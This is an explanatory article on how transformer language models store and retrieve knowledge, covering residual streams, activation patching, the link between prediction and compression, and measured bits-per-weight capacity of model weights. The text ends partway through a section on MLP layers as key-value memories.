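# Compressed knowledge in large language models and human mental models

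## Weights, activations and mental models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, given the text so far. A chatbot produces its replies by repeatedly choosing from those probabilities. To train the model, developers run it over trillions of words and keep adjusting its internal numbers so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. After training, the numbers stay fixed and take up far less space than the text did. The program will then complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", even though nobody entered that fact by hand.

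The idea that a large language model compresses knowledge has some merit. So does the further idea, held by many people, that the model's numbers must contain something like a picture of the world, comparable to what psychologists call a mental model in a person. But neither idea is clear enough to be true or false until we specify which numbers we mean, the weights or the activations, and what exactly gets smaller.

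### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the program first splits it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that it reads and predicts. Each of the five words here is one token, but a rarer word would be split into several. Each token has its own row of numbers in a large table, called its embedding vector, and the computation starts from these vectors. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, examined Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, layer by layer. Each embedding vector in that model has 2,560 numbers. The vector for "France" is the same whatever the surrounding text, so on its own it supports only crude guesses about the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example that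 "pie" often follows "apple".

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 34 of them in this Gemma model. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward block), and each part adds something to the token's vector. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole update in one line, leaving out some rescaling steps:

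$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention added and $f_i^{l}$ is what the MLP added. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. There is one stream per token, and at any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the streams are also the only channel between the parts of the network. A component in layer 20 can use what happened in layer 5 only through what remains in the streams.

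Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel. For the token "is", a head multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a query vector. It also computes a key vector and a value vector for each token up to and including "is". The head scores how well the query matches each key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their shares and adds the result to the stream of "is". If "France" has the largest share, most of the information usually comes from "France", though Zahedi and colleagues note that a token with a large share contributes little when its value vector is small. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so "France" can influence "is" but not "capital".

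The MLP part works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's vector into a longer one, suppresses the weak entries, and multiplies the result back to the original length. According to Beckmann and Queloz, these blocks hold more than two thirds of a model's weights. They say the MLPs combine what attention has brought in and add associated information, such as adding "in San Francisco" to a stream about the Golden Gate Bridge.

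After the last layer, the program multiplies the vector at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into next-token probabilities.

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied prompts like this one, mainly in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers and 117 million weights. They put 15 countries into 15 wordings of the capital-city prompt and, at each layer, decoded the last token's stream as though it were the final layer's. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Two attention heads carried most of the information from the country's position to the end of the sentence. The output of the MLP in layer 10, decoded by itself, matched neither the country nor the capital, but adding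 it to the stream shifted the total away from "France" and towards "Paris".

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives a different account of the same kind of prompt, in which early MLPs build up the vector at "France" and attention heads at the last token extract the capital from it. The two accounts overlap, since Lv and colleagues found that one of their carrying heads could also turn some countries into capitals by itself. The division of work between MLPs and attention heads may well vary from model to model.

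The formula above makes the stream a running total, so a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its negative. Beckmann and Queloz conclude instead that a layer never erases what earlier layers put there, because every layer adds. But Lv and colleagues found MLPs that cancel the output of particular heads, and the Alignment Forum post *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* relays evidence from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of neurons that respond to a direction in the stream by adding its opposite.

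### What lasts and what does not

The walk-through involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the embedding table and all the matrices. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the program computes from a given prompt, so they change when the prompt does. For a five-token prompt in Gemma-3-4B-it, the residual stream after each of the 34 layers contains 5 × 2,560 numbers, or 435,200 across all the layers. Chat systems keep some activations in memory during a conversation to avoid recomputing them, then discard them.

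Suppose a user writes: "In this story France has moved its capital to Lyon. The capital of France is". The model may well continue with "Lyon". The weights have not changed, so the next user who asks for the capital without this story will get "Paris".

"Latent space" belongs on the activation side of this divide. It is the space of all the vectors that a layer could produce, with one dimension for each number in the vector, and a prompt picks out points in it. People sometimes talk as if a model's knowledge sat in latent space, which is a bit like saying that a piano's tunes sit in the air of the room. Between prompts there is nothing there. What lasts is the weights, and they determine which inputs land where and what follows from landing there. Beckmann and Queloz make the same point about features, meaning the properties or concepts that a model encodes in its activations, often as directions: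 we notice a feature when it activates, but it is the weights that dispose the network to activate that way. (A model can encode more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, and pays for it in interference between them.)

### Reading a vector and changing it

One way to test whether an activation vector carries information about France is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that takes activations as its input. In the simplest case, the probe computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector and the probe has learned $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. A positive result means the probe classifies the property as present. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the activations contain information about the property. Even this conclusion requires carefully chosen examples, because a probe for "politician" whose negative examples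 contain no people may have learned only to detect "person".

Even if a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may not use that information. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

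To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers edit its activations or weights and watch the output. They can delete a component (ablation) or replace its activations with ones from another run (activation patching). Millière and Buckner illustrate patching with the prompt "The capital of France is". Researchers run this prompt and save the activations, then run "The capital of Germany is", which gives "Berlin". They then run the German prompt again with one component's activations replaced by the saved French ones. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that affects the answer.

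The two methods can disagree, and a question with a hidden middle step shows how. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", and when they suppressed its features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". (They also say that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so this is a success story from a biased sample.)

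Zahedi and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma. They replaced the trained probe with a lens, a readout that turns any intermediate vector into a ranking of words. They could read "Texas" at the token "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the final "is" from layer 23. Swapping one state for another at the city token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, while random edits never did. The same swap at the final token worked at most 8% of the time, and on the Dallas question it made the model say "California" instead of its capital. They conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of "Texas" at the city token and does not use the one at the final token.

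That is probably right for this model and this narrow set of questions, all of which it had answered correctly before the edits. But a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the edit may have missed the form in which the network uses the information. For example, Zahedi and colleagues' swaps almost never worked on antonyms, yet pasting in the whole vector from a prompt with the other word worked 80% of the time. The vector therefore contained information that the network was using and that the swap had failed to change.

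### Concepts and mental models

A concept groups different things as one kind, in a mind or a computation. Someone with the concept of a key can recognise both a brass key and a plastic hotel card as keys, and can guess what an unfamiliar object is for when told it is a key.

A mental model, in psychology, is a person's internal representation of a situation or a system, which the person uses to reason about it and predict it. You hear that Anna left her keys in a café and took the last train home. You now have an arrangement in mind, with the keys in one place and Anna in another, and from it you can work out that she will be stuck at her front door, though nobody said so. The concepts of key, train and door were yours years ago. The arrangement is new, and if you hear that a neighbour has a spare, you change the arrangement and leave the concepts alone. (Theories differ on what mental models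 consist of, and psychologists also use the term for longer-lasting knowledge, such as how someone thinks a thermostat works.)

As a useful first approximation, a person's concepts correspond to a language model's weights, and a person's mental model of a situation corresponds to its activations. Showing that a language model has stored the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist doesn't show that it can keep track of where Anna's keys are over ten sentences, or the reverse. Researchers speak of a world model when a system has an internal representation of the states of some domain and of how they change, and uses it to produce its output. Human and machine differ, however, in what they retain. A person who hears about Anna may remember it next week, while an ordinary language model keeps nothing from a prompt unless somebody stores the text or trains the model further.

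### Three things called compression

In the most literal sense, compression means coding text in fewer bits. A code can use a predictor's probabilities to encode likely tokens in few bits and unlikely ones in many. If the predictor gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", the word takes very few bits to encode. Anyone with the same predictor can recover the original text exactly.

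People also call this knowledge compressed because a limited number of weights holds a great deal of it. The weights of GPT-2 small take up less than half a gigabyte at four bytes each, and OpenAI trained the model on about 40 gigabytes of web text. Nobody could recover all of that text from the weights, but one can retrieve the names of capital cities with questions worded in many ways.

People also use "compression" to mean grouping many things under one concept. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a single direction in the model's activations that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates when the text names the bridge, when the text says only "the coloured bridge in SF", when the language is not English, and when the input is a picture of the bridge.

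An ordinary zip program compresses text by spotting repeated strings, without learning anything about France. A language model can also have knowledge in its weights that its predictions understate. Lv and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right capital a probability of 5.53% in their prompts, partly because its last layer pushes the stream towards common words. They interpret this as a hedge that lowers the penalty for confident mistakes across ordinary text. When they blocked the effect without retraining the model, the probability rose to 25.93%. A code built on the model would then need about 1.9 bits for a capital instead of 4.2, even though the facts in the weights had not changed.

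A network can also store knowledge without grouping it in any useful way. Beckmann and Queloz describe a training phenomenon called grokking, in which a network first memorises its examples and does badly on new ones, then, after much more training, abruptly gets the new ones right while measures of its internal complexity fall. During the memorising phase, the weights hold the examples but no rule that carries over to other cases. Grouping is also in one respect the reverse of coding a text, because it discards differences, while a code for text must keep them all. Classing a poodle and a Great Dane together as "dog", for example, discards the difference between them.

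## How predicting text amounts to compressing it

Coding text in fewer bits has the most exact theory of all the things people call compression. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the core of this theory in 1948. It relates the length of a compressed file to how well one can predict its contents.

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a list of eight equally likely messages. Each has probability 1/8 and takes 3 bits to pick out, since three yes-or-no answers distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 cases. In general, a message with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. When some messages are more likely than others, giving the likelier ones shorter codes reduces the average length, but the codes can't all be short. If one message has the code "0", every other code must begin with "1", or the receiver couldn't tell where a code ends. That one code therefore uses up half of the possibilities. *Agentic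 System as Compressor* (2026) accordingly describes code lengths as a probability budget, in which a code of $\ell$ bits uses $2^{-\ell}$ and the total cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a language model has read "The cat sat" and the text continues "on the mat". If the model gives probabilities of 1/2 to "on", 1/4 to "the" and 1/8 to "mat" as it reaches each token, encoding the three tokens takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Someone without a model, who treats all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary as equally likely, needs about 15.6 bits per token, or about 47 bits for the three.

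Most real probabilities are numbers like 0.37, which don't correspond to a whole number of bits, and rounding up each token's code length would waste part of a bit every time. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, avoids this by giving one code to the entire text. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose "on" gets the lower half, from 0 to 0.5. The encoder then divides that half using the model's probabilities for the token after "on", and "the" gets a quarter of it, from 0.25 to 0.375. "Mat" gets an eighth of that, from 0.25 to 0.265625. This last interval is 1/64 wide, the product of the three probabilities, and it contains exactly the numbers that begin 0.010000 in binary, so the encoder sends the six bits 010000.

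The receiver runs the same model, finds that the number lies in the part belonging to "on", feeds "on" to the model, and divides again. The two copies of the model must agree very precisely, because one different division could garble everything after it. The final interval rarely lines up with binary fractions as neatly as it does here, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for the whole text, however long it is.

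They also derive what this means on average. If texts come from a source $D$, and the model $M$ supplies the probabilities, then

$$\text{expected code length} \le H(D) + KL(D\,\|\,M) + 2$$

$H(D)$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed with a perfect predictor. $KL(D\,\|\,M)$ is the number of extra bits needed because the model's probabilities are off. Their sum is the cross-entropy. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the loss that training reduces, which is the average negative log probability of the token that actually comes next. A lower loss therefore means a shorter file, regardless of how the model works internally.

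Software usually reports the loss in natural logarithms, so it has to be divided by ln 2 to get bits. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports a loss of 2.6 for a small model on web text, where a token covers 3.92 bytes on average. Dividing 2.6 by ln 2 gives 3.75 bits per token, and dividing again by 3.92 gives 0.96 bits per byte. A byte is 8 bits, so the text would shrink to about 12% of its original size.

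Entropy sets a lower limit on the average compressed size of text. A model can go below that limit on its training text by memorising arbitrary details, such as which of two equally good adjectives the writer chose. Badger and Neligeorge offer a proof that training a model past this limit makes it worse on new text.

### Turning a compressor into a predictor

In *Language Modeling is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) also did the reverse, using a compressor to make predictions. They appended each possible next byte to a text, compressed every version, and treated the bytes that lengthened the file least as the most likely. The byte $b$ gets a probability proportional to $2^{\ell(x)-\ell(xb)}$, where $\ell(x)$ is the compressed length of the text $x$. They used this method with gzip, a common compression program, to fill in the missing half of photographs row by row, and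 the results were very noisy. Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, produced much less noisy pictures, but they were also incoherent.

Mazor and colleagues give a reason why this direction works less well. They prove that one can build a good predictor from any good compressor that preserves order, as arithmetic coding does, meaning that texts earlier in a dictionary-style ordering get earlier codes. Without that property, the conversion can fail completely if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

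Every good predictor can be used to build a good compressor, but some perfect compressors can't be used to build a usable predictor. Suppose a program generates a long, random-looking string from a short key, and a file contains the string followed by the key. A compressor can read the key at the end of the file, store only the key, and regenerate the rest. A predictor working from left to right reaches the key only after the string, so it has to treat the string as noise.

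### Counting the model as part of the file

In their best-known result, Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and speech from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures come from the abstract. A results table in the same paper gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which are still better than PNG and FLAC. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it adapted to each sample from at most 2,048 bytes of it.

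This result depends on the set-up. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) used 13 open models to compress images and audio, and the files grew. Meta's Llama 2 7B had compressed images to 53.4% of their original size in the DeepMind experiments, but in this study it expanded them to 182.3%. Li and colleagues used tokens reserved for single raw bytes. These tokens are probably rare in training text, which may explain much of the difference.

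All these percentages leave out the model, which the receiver also needs. The gzip program takes up a few kilobytes. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and each test set was one gigabyte. For the gigabyte of Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues report both ways of counting:

| Compressor | Compressed text only | Compressed text plus model |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
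| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

With the model included, Chinchilla's "compressed" file is 140 times the size of the original. A tiny transformer trained on a tenth of the same Wikipedia text compresses best. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla would need to compress about 950 gigabytes of text before it beat LZMA2. Its training data came to 1.4 trillion tokens, or several terabytes, so at that scale it would probably beat LZMA2 even with its weights included.

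### Short descriptions and the process behind the data

Adding the model to the bill is the central idea of minimum description length, a principle for choosing between explanations of data. The best hypothesis $H$ for the data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number it takes to write down the data once you have the hypothesis.

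One way to store the answers in a file of sums of two-digit numbers, such as "37 + 58 = 95", is to write each one out. This takes about 7.5 bits per answer, because there are 179 possible answers, from 20 to 198. A lookup table covering all 8,100 pairs of numbers takes about 61,000 bits, and a short program that adds might take 1,000, but with either one the answers need no further bits. For a file of ten sums, writing out the answers takes the fewest bits, at 75. Beyond about 130 sums, the adding program takes the fewest, and it also handles sums that aren't in the file.

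The main argument that compression leads to understanding is that, given enough data, the shortest description will exploit whatever process produced the data, so pushing for shorter codes favours finding that process. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version, "comprehension is compression!", and credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the observation that next-word prediction drives a network to compress its training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, calls it a prevailing view that good compression can give rise to intelligence.

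A network with billions of weights can provide a short description of its training text because nobody has to send the weights. Sender and receiver start from the same untrained network and the same training script. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, the receiver decodes it, both train on it, and they repeat this for each batch. Delétang and colleagues call this prequential coding. The total length of the description is the length of the script plus the sum of the losses during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the researcher Jack Rae proposed the same quantity, the area under the training curve, as a practical measure of compression in a 2023 talk. By this measure, the faster a network learns from its text, the more it compresses that text, however many weights it has.

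The argument still has a gap, because training may never find a short description even if one exists. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that outputs a given file, and training only lowers the loss in small steps, starting from random weights.

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also do better on tests. They compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area, they collected roughly 100 million characters or more of recent text (web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers) and measured how many bits per character each model would need to encode it. Models that needed fewer bits tended to have higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be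 a perfect straight line. The fitted line missed the models' average scores by about 3 percentage points.

The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the tests, for example when web pages were paired with mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues left three of Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit. Those models had probably trained on benchmark questions, and they scored higher than their compression predicted. Leaving them out was reasonable, but they are examples of scores rising without a matching improvement in compression.

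Later tests have mostly supported the link, though it may not be linear. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on a wider range of programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relation. A short stretch of a logarithmic curve looks straight, so the two results may not conflict much. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) tested 80 base models, which have had no later training as assistants, on 7,000 documents from July 2026. The best, Google's Gemma-4-31B, compressed the documents to an average of 6.00% of their original size, again without counting the weights. Models that compressed technical text better also scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with a rank correlation of −0.884.

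Model size could account for much of that correlation. Tan and colleagues found that a curve based only on the number of weights accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression, and larger models also tend to do better on exams. *Information Capacity* (2025) therefore measures compression relative to the computation a model needs. This figure stays fairly constant across models of different sizes in the same series.

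Li and colleagues compared seven models of roughly the same size, about 7 billion weights. The models' ranking by how well they compressed new code matched their ranking on HumanEval, a programming test, except that two neighbours swapped places. Their ranking by compression of scientific papers matched their ranking on the MMLU exam less closely, since InternLM-7B came fourth on the exam but last at compression. Compression therefore seems to track something besides size, at least for coding, but seven models is a small sample.

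Huang and colleagues excluded chat models because training on conversations stops a model from being a general-purpose text compressor. This training can make a model more useful to talk to but worse at compressing other text, such as a novel.

### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* in the *New Yorker*. JPEG is a lossy image format, which means it saves space by discarding detail. Rate-distortion theory studies how much detail one must lose for a given saving in space. Chiang begins with a photocopier that printed the same area for three different rooms on a floor plan. Its lossy software had treated the labels as identical and stored only one, so the copies were sharp and readable but showed incorrect areas.

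He suggests that ChatGPT is a similarly lossy copy of the text of the web. It keeps the gist but usually can't reproduce the exact words, and its fabrications are what you'd expect from a copy that fills its gaps with plausible text. He thinks ChatGPT also looks cleverer for paraphrasing than it would for quoting, because we assume that a student who puts something in her own words has understood it.

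The compression in the DeepMind experiments was lossless, but this does not contradict Chiang's point, which was about the weights alone. Chinchilla's weights and an 83-megabyte code are together enough to restore the gigabyte of Wikipedia exactly, because the code supplies whatever information the model's predictions lack. The weights themselves hold only what training happened to leave there. How many bits of fact a weight can hold is a separate measurement.

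A better reply is that a language model helps compress text written after it was trained, whereas a JPEG of one photograph doesn't help store a different one. Data from Li and colleagues partly support both views. They followed 500 Wikipedia articles month by month from 2017 to 2023. LLaMA-65B, an early Meta model whose training data came mostly from 2020 or before, compressed the 2023 versions to 4.67% of their original size, which was 1.10 percentage points worse than for the earlier versions. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA got only 0.33 points worse. The 2023 text wasn't harder to compress, since gzip did slightly better on it. So some of the large model's success probably came from memory of its training text, as Chiang's comparison suggests. But on scientific papers the same model did as well in 2023 as before, at about 8.4%. A blurred copy of old papers could do that only if it also contained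 patterns that carry over to new ones.

Chiang wrote that the best way to compress a file of sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic, but he doubted that GPT-3 had done so, because its accuracy fell to about 10% on five-digit numbers. Later models do far better, and in the grokking experiments small networks moved from memorising examples to using a rule. Chiang's comparison still describes fairly well what happens to rare facts and exact wording. Researchers have to test each rule separately to find out whether a model has learned it.

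### From compressing well to understanding

A model that compresses new text to 6% of its size must have captured many regularities in how people write. Gzip, by comparison, compresses a Wikipedia file to about a third of its size. But the equivalence between prediction and compression is mathematical, and it also holds for a table of letter frequencies, or for the person whom Shannon asked to guess the next letter of an English text in 1951. *Why We Care About Understanding* adds that philosophers who try to explain what understanding is give compression little prominence, which would be odd if understanding and compression were the same thing.

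The file of sums shows what the bookkeeping leaves out. If we don't count the size of the model, the lookup table and the adding program have exactly the same code length, zero bits per answer. To tell them apart we'd have to count their size, try sums that aren't in the table, or open them up and look.

A low loss also doesn't prove that the knowledge is in the weights. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained Qwen3 models on exam questions, each with eight documents attached, and varied how many of the documents were relevant. Models trained with more relevant documents did better at test time when given helpful documents, but worse when given none or misleading ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues propose that a model can lower its loss by using what is in the prompt, which makes it less necessary to store the same information in the weights.

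Sutskever argues that good enough prediction requires understanding. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the murderer. To predict the name, he says, a model has to have followed the plot. That seems right for that one token, at least if the novel is new and the name isn't easy to guess from the conventions of the genre. But the loss is an average over all the tokens. At 3.75 bits per token, a detective story of only 1,000 tokens takes 3,750 bits to encode. If a better model gives the murderer's name a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/64, it saves 5 bits, or about 0.13% of the total, and slightly better predictions of where the commas go could save as much.

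## How facts are stored in the weights and looked up

Chinchilla could restore a gigabyte of Wikipedia only because a separate code supplied whatever its weights lacked. When someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France without attaching any documents, it has no such code and has to answer from its weights. Nobody knows how much factual information a commercial model's training text contains, so it is hard to measure how much its weights hold. Researchers therefore train small models on invented data, whose information content they can calculate exactly.

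### Bits per weight

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used a program to generate short English biographies of millions of fictional people. The program randomly assigned each person a name, pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. None of these facts can be inferred from the others, so a model can only answer questions about a person correctly by storing them. Specifying an employer from a list of 263 takes $\log_2 263$, or about 8, bits, and specifying a birth date from 67,200 possibilities takes about 16. Together, the facts other than the name take 47.6 bits per person, and the name takes a few more.

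Allen-Zhu and Li measured the loss only on the tokens that carry these facts, since a stock phrase about receiving guidance from professors tells the reader nothing about the person. If the model gives the right employer a probability of 1/4, it still lacks 2 bits and has learned about 6 of the 8. Adding this up over all the people and dividing by the number of weights gives the capacity ratio:

$$R = \frac{N\,(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + N\,(\log_2 S_0 - \ell_{\text{value}})}{P}$$

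Here $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of weights, $N_0$ the number of possible names (160 million), and $S_0$ the number of possible sets of attributes. The two $\ell$ terms are the average losses, in bits, on a name and on a set of attributes.

In models built like GPT-2, with between 1 million and 500 million weights, the knowledge stored peaked at slightly over 2 bits per weight and never went above 2.3. The depth and width of the network made little difference. The information about a million people, including their names, amounts to about 55 million bits, so a model with about 30 million weights can learn it nearly perfectly. But reaching this capacity requires the training text to mention each fact 1,000 times. With 100 mentions, the peak fell to about 1 bit per weight.

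How many facts a model can store also depends on the rest of its training text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for facts with 100 mentions fell to a twentieth. It fell only by half when they put a special token in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens instead of English. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 704 bits (11 per token) and no patterns to learn. After training, they calculated how many bits each sequence still took to encode with the model's help, and counted the saving as memorized. As they added data, the total memorized rose until it reached a ceiling. For a model with 6.86 million weights, the ceiling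 was about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. The average across all the models was 3.5 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights, which they summarize as about 3.6.

Two differences in method may explain why one figure is nearly twice the other. A random sequence always runs the same way, whereas a model trained on the biographies has to get from a name to an employer through dozens of wordings, in any order. The biography figure also leaves out whatever the model learned about English, though that can't explain much of the gap in the larger models. Training time probably matters too. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model with 36,000 sequences to learn saw each of them about 57,000 times. Quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits, is a weaker explanation. Morris and colleagues describe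 the lower figure as an estimate made that way, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated their 2 bits from the loss and rounded the weights afterwards. Rounding to 8 bits per weight barely reduced the capacity, while rounding to 4 more than halved it.

Measurements with random data don't always give 3.6 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports the same kind of measurement on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model fixed. An adapter for the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 stored 2.00 bits per weight, though its true capacity may be higher because the training was short.

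A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on only one biography per person, in fixed wording. The models could memorize the text but answer almost no questions about the people in it. Training on several different wordings of each biography fixed this.

### More text than the weights can hold

Real text contains patterns as well as arbitrary detail, so a model can predict a passage well without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of 2<sup>100</sup>. A model that can do the multiplication would produce the number whether or not it had seen the passage. To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model, usually one trained on far more text, which stands for general knowledge of the language. What they call unintended memorization of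 a passage $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - \min\big(L_{\text{ref}}(x),\, L_{\text{model}}(x)\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of bits it takes to encode the passage with each model. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorized 50 bits of it. Whatever both models can predict counts as generalization.

Morris and colleagues trained models on collections of web text ranging from very few passages to very many, with all duplicates removed. The models memorized small collections more or less completely. As the collection approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting new text. Once the collection exceeded that capacity, predictions of new text improved quickly and memorization of individual passages fell. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store passages separately has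 to save space by using what they share. They call this change grokking, although it comes from adding data rather than from training longer on the same data, as in the grokking described earlier.

When given the first 32 tokens of a passage, models trained on very small collections always reproduced the rest word for word. Models trained on large collections did so about as often for passages outside their training data as for passages in it, so the few successes were probably good guesses.

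Suppose these figures carry over to a model of ordinary size. One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits each, the weights can hold 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. The small model quoted earlier needed 3.75 bits per token to encode web text. At that rate, the weights could store about 7.7 billion tokens word for word, or one in every 2,000, if they stored nothing else. Most of the text therefore can't be stored verbatim. But the calculation only limits the total, so the weights can still hold a licence notice or a famous speech that occurs thousands of times in the training text.

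At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight, the same weights could hold the attributes of about 336 million invented people. They estimate that a model with 7 billion weights can store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks together, although they are only guessing how much those sources contain.

Both calculations extrapolate a long way. Morris and colleagues measured capacity only in models with up to 20 million weights. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but used them to test a related prediction about how well someone can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. For the largest model, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 with three sizes of dataset, and got 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. These results are decent support for the general picture at that size, but nobody has repeated the capacity measurement on models as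 large as the ones people use.

Another way to study large models is to ask them obscure questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026; not Allen-Zhu's co-author) contains 1,400 of them. Many ask for the year in which a museum, bridge or sports club opened, or for the field of a little-known computer scientist. If all we know about a museum is that it opened in one of 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits, and no clever encoding can reduce that. Across 93 models of publicly known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

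Better training methods have evidently improved how well models of a given size reason, but not how many facts they store. On reasoning tests, recent small models match much larger old ones. Among models of equal size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on Li's questions rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

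Some of the link between scores and model size comes from the way Li chose the questions. He sorted them by difficulty using six models of increasing size, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. SimpleQA, a factual test that he did not design, also showed almost no gain over time, though he had scores for only ten models. Li uses the scores to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. These estimates are very rough. His range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion weights, and the method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

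His data also show that the weights can lack facts even about famous things. For prominent places and institutions, the models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention the year it opened, so the year appears in the training data much less often than the name.

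### One lookup, step by step

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model continues with "Seattle". The embedding vector for "Needle" contains no information about Seattle, and the word more often means a sewing needle. In the early layers, attention heads copy information from "Space" into the stream at "Needle", the last token of the subject. That stream contains enough information to identify the tower only after this step.

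The MLP part of the next layers can then add what the model has stored about it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that the MLP computation described earlier has the same form as a lookup in a memory:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

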